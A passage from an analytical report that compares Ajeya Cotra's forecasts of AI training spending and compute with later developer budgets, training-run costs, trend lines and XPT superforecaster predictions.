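Cotra capped long-run spending on one run at 1% of the largest economy's output. That is below the totals for both the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US output spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, and Cotra assumed it would grow 3% a year. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years from $1 billion in 2025 would reach the cap in about 2047, or later if spending growth slows along the way, as it does in her model.

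### Raising the money

Anthropic, which didn't exist when Cotra wrote her report, is the best test of the first premise so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a reading of the company's stock market prospectus, notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. By the end of September 2026 it had also committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Google and Broadcom account for nearly a third of that sum, and *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher 2026) lists deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX worth more than $100 billion each.

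A developer can commit hundreds of billions of dollars about fourteen years earlier than Cotra guessed. But the commitments run for years and pay for serving customers as well as training, so they aren't what she meant by the budget of a single project.

The money also comes from customers, a source that Cotra's argument hardly used. She added up cash and borrowing, as one would for a speculative venture. In Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rises from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion more than covered the nearly $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure.

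Outside finance still matters because someone has to buy the chips before anyone can rent them. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. These are mostly the companies whose cash Cotra counted. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

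### Testing the ratio on OpenAI's 2024 spending

OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computation it used. Epoch AI estimates the total at $6.8 billion, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors: $3 billion for training, $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). The documents gave $1 billion for research, with the cost spread over "multiple years"; Epoch assumed two years and doubled the figure. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch combines them as $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

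OpenAI's largest run of that year produced GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated its cost from three ranges, each running from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of the run in days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Multiplying the midpoints gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $400 million. Using all three low values gives $130 million, and using all three high values gives $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. Epoch's other rough estimate for GPT-4.5, based on its share of Grok 4's cost, is only about $200 million.

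At a cost of $400 million, the final run took 8% of the year's R&D computing budget and 6% of the total computing budget. R&D computation cost 12.5 times as much as the run, a little above the top of Cotra's range. If the run cost $200 million, the ratio would be 25.

A company's R&D for a year covers more than one project, though. In 2024 OpenAI also worked on GPT-4o, its first reasoning models and the video generator Sora. If GPT-4.5 took no more than four-fifths of the R&D computation, the project cost at most ten times as much as the run, as Cotra expected. With the lower estimate of the run's cost, that limit falls to two-fifths. Her definition also includes salaries and data, which would raise the ratio. GPT-4 fits her range comfortably, since on the amortised measure its whole development probably cost 3.5 to 5 times as much as its final run.

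*Report on Frontier Model Training* gives a cost of about $60 million to rent the hardware for GPT-4's final run and about $500 million to buy it. The ratio of about eight doesn't provide another check on the largest run's share of the computing budget, because the $500 million is the purchase price of the hardware, not the cost of developing GPT-4.

The other final runs account for little of the remaining R&D bill. Epoch gives a range of training FLOP for each of the other main models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Even at the top of every range, with H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, these runs would have cost $300–400 million in total. With GPT-4.5 included, the final runs would come to less than a sixth of the $5 billion. Most of the R&D computation must therefore have gone to experiments, preliminary trial runs, and models that OpenAI didn't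 release.

The share of computation that goes to research varies a good deal between companies. Epoch AI collected figures for three others.

| Company | Period | R&D computation | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
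| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two Chinese companies had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. The figures for Anthropic are less certain, because Epoch worked out the inference cost from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. The company with the highest revenue spends the smallest share on research, and the company with the lowest revenue spends the largest, as one would expect if inference grows with sales.

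### Why the largest run stopped absorbing the budget

Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. He said that using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for its users and its experiments. Few data centres were large enough for such a run, and splitting a run between several makes it less efficient.

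If a company's largest training run uses a constant share of its chips, increasing the run's compute a hundredfold every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year. OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, which would allow a hundredfold increase only every 3.3 years.

Large models remain expensive long after training ends because serving users also takes computation. Processing a token for a user takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so serving matches the training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and it then processes a trillion tokens a day for users, serving matches training after 45 days. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times as much computation for both, so it would also take 45 days.

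A developer can avoid much of that cost by improving a smaller model through longer training or more reinforcement learning, which adds a one-time cost but doesn't make each token more expensive to serve. Reasoning models offset some of this saving because they write much more text before they answer. In 2024 and 2025, though, reinforcement learning still gave improvements similar to those from pretraining for a small fraction of the money.

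GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at the other approach. Josh You believes OpenAI found it worse at writing code than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, a choice about where to use scarce chips. It could have waited another year for a cluster big enough to train a much larger model, but its competitors were releasing better models.

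Experiments need the same chips as the largest run. Developers test training methods on a small scale before they commit to a long run, because a mistake would waste the whole run. Grok 4 is the usual example of a developer relying on more computation instead. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". The model held the record for training computation but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

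Transformer called this a pause and expected large pretraining runs to become attractive again as reinforcement learning grew more expensive and new data centres opened. The large run behind GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction, but by then OpenAI's budget had grown much faster than its largest run.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres at the end of each year: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these into the equivalent of roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

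Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He estimates that OpenAI's is growing about 3× a year. The table compares these budgets with Cotra's forecast of spending on the largest run, which starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows by 1.32× a year. The project column shows 2 and 10 times her figure for the run.

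| Year | OpenAI, all computing | Anthropic, all computing | Cotra's largest run | Cotra's whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16 billion | $6.8 billion | $1 billion | $2–10 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion | $40 billion a year by the third quarter | $1.3 billion | $3–13 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 figure is the sum of Epoch's estimates for R&D and inference. It agrees with separate reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's 2026 spending will be below $40 billion because spending was much lower early in the year. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $29 billion, a little over four times the 2025 figure.

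Part of the rise comes from higher prices. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but third-quarter demand was higher than it had planned for. Deutscher reports a $5 billion charge for hardware Anthropic had to buy at short notice and at a premium. Epoch AI found that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Spending is therefore an unreliable guide to how fast a company's computing power grew this year.

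OpenAI's $50 billion is about four times the top of Cotra's range for a whole project and nearly twenty times the bottom, but the comparison is unfair to her because the $50 billion includes the cost of serving customers. Older splits between research and serving give a rough correction. R&D took 74% of OpenAI's computation in 2024 and 60% of Anthropic's in 2025, and Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's, leaving 56% for R&D. At 56–74% of the total, OpenAI's R&D computation for 2026 would cost $28–37 billion, more than twice the top of Cotra's range, not counting salaries.

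The true share could be lower, since inference may have taken a larger part of the budget as revenue grew so fast. The share would have to fall to 26% to bring OpenAI's R&D computation within her range, and to about 33% for Anthropic at its current rate of spending. Both would be large drops in a year or two.

OpenAI's largest training run has fallen as a share of its computing budget. Astra cost an estimated $500 million to $780 million, based on the earlier estimates for a three-month run on 100,000 Blackwell chips. That is 1–1.6% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. GPT-4.5 took 3–6% of the 2024 budget, depending on which estimate of its cost is right. Astra would have had to cost at least $1.5 billion to match even the low end of that range.

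If those estimates for Astra are about right, the cost of the most expensive known run has grown by a factor of at most 1.6 in the fourteen months since Grok 4. That is a yearly factor of between 1 and 1.5, a range that includes Cotra's 1.32. She may have been right that growth in spending on single runs would slow after 2025, but she expected the cause to be limits on how much money developers could raise. They have raised far more than she assumed and spent most of it on other things.

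Astral Codex Ten says Cotra was close on willingness to spend and "more or less predicted the giant data center buildout". She was close on the quantity she defined, the cost of one run, but the claim about the buildout gives her too much credit. A project of $3–13 billion in 2026 is a small part of what one developer now spends on computation in a year, and the data centres serve many developers and their customers.

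### The largest run as the thing to forecast

Cotra had a good reason to forecast a single run. Her estimate of what a transformative system needs is also for one run, so the comparison can't use a company's whole budget instead. But developers now spend less on one run than they could. A tenth of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, $5 billion, would buy about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one model at late-2026 prices, ten times the estimate for Astra. Finishing that run in three months would take about a million Blackwell chips. The record therefore understates what the richest developers could afford if they thought, as Cotra assumed they would, that one enormous run was the best use of their money.

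In her model, the effect of spending on experiments appears separately, as gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of those gains doesn't depend on how much a developer spends on research. In practice, a developer can choose between a larger run now and experiments that make the next run more efficient. When it chooses experiments, spending on the largest run looks low and algorithmic progress looks fast.

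Company computing budgets are becoming easier to observe than training runs, now that Anthropic must report its computing costs to its shareholders. Data on how companies divide their computing between uses are still weak. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal from Anthropic, recommends that developers publish three measures, one of which is how they allocate computation.

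Extending the growth of budgets instead runs into a different limit, the world's supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Starting from 20%, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or 3% of US output.

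Cotra's cap of 1% of the economy would be a little over $300 billion for an economy of that size. If OpenAI's total computing budget kept tripling, it would pass the cap in 2028, about two decades before spending on a single run reaches it in her forecast. Epoch doubts that such growth can last unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

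## Forecasts from trend lines and from superforecasters

Cotra estimated spending and FLOP per dollar separately and multiplied them. Other forecasters used simpler methods. Some extended a line fitted to the computation used in past training runs, and the organisers of the XPT asked people with good forecasting records for their judgement. By 2025 the best-known trend line was more than a hundred times too high, while a single training run had already cost more than the XPT's superforecasters expected for 2050.

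### OpenAI's 2018 trend line

Cotra used OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) as a guide to the recent pace of growth. OpenAI estimated the training compute of fifteen well-known systems, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular. By AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest run had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. That is a factor of 11.5 a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

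OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, but some were rougher. Its estimate for Google's translation system, one of the largest in the set, includes a guessed multiplier of about 32, because Google trained the production version on far more text than the published one.

The growth was real, though, even without AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for about five and a half days. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project of late 2016, used 800 cards for 28 days, and each card was about 2.7 times as fast as AlexNet's. That is 5,400 times as much computation after four years, or a doubling about every four months. Most of the increase came from using 400 times as many cards. A large company can afford to go from two cards to 800, but a second 400-fold increase would have required 320,000.

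OpenAI argued that the trend could last "for several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. Its reason was that the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It did not give a dated forecast, and it warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue.

Growth slowed almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) reports that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend would have produced about ten doublings.

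If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3's release in May 2020, it would have doubled eighteen times by July 2025, reaching 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a single run. Grok 4, the largest known run at that date, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the extended trend is 160 times too high. At the price per FLOP that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Grok 4, the projected run would have cost about $80 billion.

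### When the trend would become unaffordable

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out how long OpenAI's trend could last. They estimated its cost from what Google charged to rent its chips, and assumed the chips ran at full speed, which keeps the estimate low. They first assumed that the rental price would stay constant.

| Date | Cost of the largest run if the trend continued | Comparison |
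|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | GPT-3, $1.65 million at the same prices |
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | over $20 trillion | Total US output |

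Cheaper chips would barely delay the date when the cost passes US output. That date would move from June to November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. At this pace of growth, each halving of the price adds only 3.4 months.

The supply of chips sets a similar limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, a figure they thought was probably too high. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of those chips for three years. A tenfold error in the estimate would move that date by only a year.

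They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and perhaps already had. GPT-3 was trained with a fifth or a sixth of the compute that the trend line implied for its release date. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Megatron-Turing NLG.

Lohn and Musser were right that elevenfold growth had to end, but their argument did not establish what rate would replace it, and they did not forecast one. They expected computing power to keep growing more slowly, and future progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications.

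They gave two examples of very large models, and real training runs have since reached about the scale of both. One was a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, which they thought would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4 used roughly half that much computation, and Gemini Ultra passed the figure in December 2023. The other had 100 trillion parameters, and they estimated that it would need 83,000 chips for a year and cost over $2 billion. At their assumed speed per chip, that is about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI used about that much to train Grok 4 three and a half years after their estimate, for an estimated $490 million.

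They also considered communication between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips. Megatron-Turing NLG had used 4,480 chips. Grok 3's pretraining used about 100,000, so this obstacle was much less severe than those experts feared.

They were too pessimistic about chip prices. They found that the A100 offered only 5% more speed per dollar than the V100, but they compared cloud prices and 32-bit speeds. Developers train mostly in 16-bit format, where the A100 was nearly twice as fast per dollar of purchase price.

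### Slower trend lines

In early 2022, researchers from Epoch AI fitted new trends to a larger set of models. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, much more slowly than in OpenAI's data. They fitted a separate trend to the largest models of recent years, whose training compute doubled only about every ten months. The table extends each rate from GPT-3 to July 2025.

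| Trend | Doubling time | Yearly factor | FLOP in July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 160 times too high |
| Epoch AI, 2022, notable models | 5.7 months | 4.3 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about equal |
| Rounded to six months | 6 months | 4 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2022, largest models | 10 months | 2.3 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 24 times too low |
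| Moore's law | 24 months | 1.4 | 2 × 10²⁴ | nearly 300 times too low |

The trend for notable models in general best predicted the largest run. A forecaster in 2022 would more naturally have used the trend for the largest models, and would have been too low by a factor of 24. The rates in the table come from overlapping data and differ mainly in which models they cover and when the fit begins, so extending a trend line takes a good deal of judgement too.

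The same group also published a projection to 2080, based on the six-month doubling. They assumed that developers could not keep increasing spending forever to make compute grow faster than Moore's law, and that growth would eventually return to a doubling about every 20 months. To estimate when, they updated a calculation from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), an early response to OpenAI's post. They gave a 75% weight to fast growth lasting about another eight years, 20% to twelve years and 5% to eighteen.

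The researchers' central figure for 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. In January 2025 that was slightly more compute than the largest known released model had used. Grok 3 passed the top of the range in February, and by July the central figure was too low by a factor of six. For 2030 they projected about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than OpenAI's trend reaches in 2025. Without any gain in algorithmic efficiency, the largest run would pass the median of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements in August 2046. The researchers described these numbers as projections of past trends, not their overall predictions.

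### What the tournament asked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks, put them into teams, and asked each team to write down its reasoning. Forecasters gave a median and a range for each question and could revise their answers until 31 October. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that Hadshar later used as inputs to Cotra's model.

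One question was how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, with unreleased models included. The 2050 figures below are calculated from the growth rates that Hadshar inferred.

| Superforecasters' forecast | 2024 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $35 million | about $100 million | about $300 million |
| 95th percentile | $70 million | $250 million | about $1 billion |

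The median forecast doubles every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, or about 9% growth a year. The forecasters expected growth of about 19% a year until 2030 and less than 6% a year after that. The cost of the most expensive run has actually grown about threefold a year since 2020.

The forecast for 2024 is the most defensible of the three. GPT-4 cost about $40 million on the amortised measure, and OpenAI probably finished training it before the tournament closed. The most expensive 2024 release in Epoch AI's table cost $50 million, above the forecasters' median but inside their range. At rental prices, it would have cost about $100 million, which is outside the range. Training for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 was also under way by the end of the year, at several times the cost.

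The forecast for 2030 proved too low within three years. Training Grok 4 in 2025 cost nearly five times the median forecast and twice the 95th percentile.

The experts forecast the level of spending somewhat more accurately than the superforecasters did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median forecast for 2024 as $60 million. But they expected spending to grow by only 6–20% a year, compared with 6–11% for the superforecasters. Each range runs from the growth implied by the low forecasts to that implied by the high ones. Few of these experts specialised in AI.

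The experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. The discussion made the experts less accurate on this question. Such a shift was also unusual for the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's forecasts of the long-run threats much, even after four months of discussion.

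### The forecasters' reasons

Most of the low forecasts started from the cost of existing models and applied a modest multiplier. The high ones started from what companies or governments could afford, as Cotra had done, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards that limit. Hadshar collected the teams' arguments, and most of them can now be tested.

The forecasters with low estimates noted that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. One team put AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for board games, and PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, in the same cost range. This was a fair reading, since the record cost had barely changed since 2019. But the model that ended the plateau was already in training, or had just finished, during the teams' discussions.

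Another team put the cost of staying on OpenAI's trend in 2021 at $0.2–1.5 billion, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* gives the same range. The team also cited an AI Impacts post, apparently Carey's, for the view that the trend could last only a few more years, and calculated that the largest run on that trend would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. These are good reasons to reject a doubling every 3.4 months, but much weaker reasons to expect one every 8.4 years, which is thirty times slower. Every fact the team mentioned was compatible with computation growing fourfold a year.

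Several forecasters thought that developers would run out of text. Earlier that year, DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla and that models would use less computation in the near term. But computation depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so developers who follow DeepMind's advice can still use more computation by training on more text. Developers found enough text to do this, and by the six-operations rule, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

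Technology companies were also cutting costs in 2022, and one team cited Meta and Google as examples. Cotra gave the same reason for lowering her own forecast that August. These short-term cuts had little bearing on a forecast for 2030, and Meta went on to release the most expensive model of 2024 in Epoch AI's table.

Some teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size, so that costs would level off or fall after 2030. Computation per dollar improved by about 1.4× a year, but developers used the savings to train larger models and also raised their budgets. A related argument was that nobody would run an experiment for more than a few months, which might limit its cost. Frontier runs still take only a few months, but developers have increased the number of chips used in each run.

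The arguments that spending would be higher were shorter and have proved more accurate. Some forecasters noted that rich companies were competing and predicted that budgets would rise once AI products earned money. Revenue from those products now pays for much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing.

### The price of computation

In a second XPT question, forecasters predicted the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of 10⁹ FLOP/s on a widely used processor. Hadshar converted the median forecast for 2024 into 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

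The superforecasters' median for FLOP per dollar is less than a fifth of Cotra's revised figure for 2025, and Hadshar judged it already too low in 2023. But it looks very accurate compared with actual training runs. Meta got about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for Llama 3.1 405B, within 10% of the median, and xAI got about 10¹⁸ for Grok 4.

Much of the agreement was luck. In one team, five of the eight forecasters relied on outdated prices, mostly from a Wikipedia article that left out Nvidia's data centre chips, and some predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. This made computation look too expensive. But the organisers had asked for the retail price of the chip alone, without servers, networking or electricity, which made computation look too cheap. The two errors seem to have roughly cancelled out.

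Hadshar wrote that the retail price would explain most of the gap with Cotra, since Cotra had allowed for large customers paying two or three times less. But the gap is a factor of 5.4, so a discount of that size leaves a factor of about two or three unexplained.

The superforecasters were too pessimistic about the rate of improvement. They expected the price to halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, a gain of 1.18× a year, and even their most optimistic forecasts implied a halving every 2.6 years. Most measured halving times are closer to two years. The forecasters' reasons included the slowing of Moore's law, physical limits on chip manufacturing and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Part of the difference comes from the substantial gains chip designers made by using shorter number formats and moving less data around. Hadshar notes that the forecasters left such gains out because the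 organisers hadn't asked about them.

### The effect on Cotra's model

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' answers. The table gives the full results as probabilities that some developer can afford to train a transformative model.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
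| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Slow growth in spending has the largest effect. If a developer's spending on its largest run started at $35 million in 2025 and doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach about $275 million in 2050. Cotra forecasts hundreds of billions by then, roughly a thousand times more. Each dollar would also buy about nine times less computation than in Cotra's forecast, because chips would improve more slowly. Together, these differences would give the developer around ten thousand times less computation.

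One of the superforecasters' inputs, faster algorithmic progress, partly offsets their lower spending forecast. They expected the computation needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a transformative system would halve every two to three and a half years. The offset is only partial because her model limits the total gain from better algorithms to between two and five orders of magnitude.

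The superforecasters were more skeptical than the 2090 date suggests. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI (world output growing more than 15% in a year) by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. They evidently doubted much of the model besides its growth rates.

The same answers had a similar effect on the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in 2023. It estimates the computation a transformative system needs from how language models improve with scale, rather than from brains and evolution. Hadshar found that the superforecasters' answers moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' answers moved it to 2052. Growth in spending again mattered most. Epoch AI's default range for that growth was 34–91% a year, far above the forecasters' range, but even the top of Epoch AI's range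 was less than half the actual rate since then.

### Criticism and replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison, harshly criticized the spending forecasts. He could not see how the superforecasters had arrived at a median of $100 million for 2030 when GPT-4 had already cost a large part of that in 2022. He first misread the aggressive end of their forecast as $140 million for 2032, then corrected it to $250 million for 2030 and said that his objection stood.

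One reply was that the forecasters had answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI and before anyone outside the company knew much about GPT-4. Hadshar similarly argues that in October 2022 it was unclear how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. On this view the forecasts were low but not absurd. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power, and that GPT-3 had then been a widely recognised success. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 was only half the value of the computing power OpenAI had received in 2019.

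The timing is a fair excuse for the 2024 forecast, which missed by a modest factor, but much less of an excuse for the error in the growth rate. Cotra made her forecast two years earlier, with less evidence, and came within about a factor of two of the largest run in 2025. Several XPT teams had read her report and discussed her reasoning.

Kokotajlo also thought the exercise left out the most important input, the requirement distribution. With the distribution he considered reasonable and Cotra's other numbers unchanged, he got a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the distribution was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that a shift from 2050 to 2090 was large for anyone who accepted Cotra's version. Another commenter told Kokotajlo that the superforecasters' inputs would noticeably delay his own date too, because those inputs include almost no growth in spending.

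### How the tournament has scored so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute scored the forecasts on these in a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The summary gives results for four AI benchmarks but none for training costs or chip prices. On average, the superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

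The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology, so a general scepticism about technology doesn't explain these misses. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, about thirty times the actual amount.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median did better than individuals and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute cautions that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules are well suited.

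Extrapolating trends would also have helped with forecasting training costs, mainly for 2030. The forecasters took $10 million as the current level in October 2022. Epoch AI's January 2023 growth rates were 1.6× a year for large-scale systems and 3.1× a year for machine learning systems in general. At those rates, $10 million would grow to between $28 million and $116 million by the end of 2024, a range that includes the superforecasters' median. By the end of 2030, even the slower rate gives about $465 million, nearly five times the superforecasters' median and almost exactly what Grok 4 cost in 2025.

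## Which assumptions were too low, and by how much

Cotra's projections for 2025 multiply to almost exactly the size of the largest run known from that year. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on it, and her spreadsheet has a dollar buying 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP:

$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure for AlphaStar was 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If that quadrupled over five years, $1 billion would buy 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer still to Epoch's estimate. But Grok 4 cost about half what Cotra expected, and each dollar bought about two and a half times as much computation as in her spreadsheet.

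### Two errors that cancelled

If a forecast multiplies two independent inputs that are each typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √2, or about 2.7, because the errors combine like steps of a random walk on a logarithmic scale. Cotra was off by a factor of 1.25, so she was somewhat lucky.

Correcting only one of two offsetting errors makes a forecast worse. In August 2022, Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. With a billion-dollar budget, that gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times the estimate of Grok 4's training compute. In 2023, Hadshar personally estimated a budget of $650 million and about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That budget was closer than Cotra's to Grok 4's cost, but the resulting 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP was much further from Grok 4's compute than Cotra's original forecast was.

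Cotra's original forecast was more accurate than the corrected one under either estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If Grok 4 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lower estimate, the original forecast was a third too high and the corrected one nearly thirteen times too high.

Her forecast was much too high for the years before 2025. The table shows the product of her original projections for spending and FLOP per dollar at the date of each record run.

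| Model | Release | Spending path | FLOP per dollar path | Product (FLOP) | Estimated FLOP | Product ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $9 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | $59 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ | 10 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | $100 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $220 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
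| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | $410 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 |

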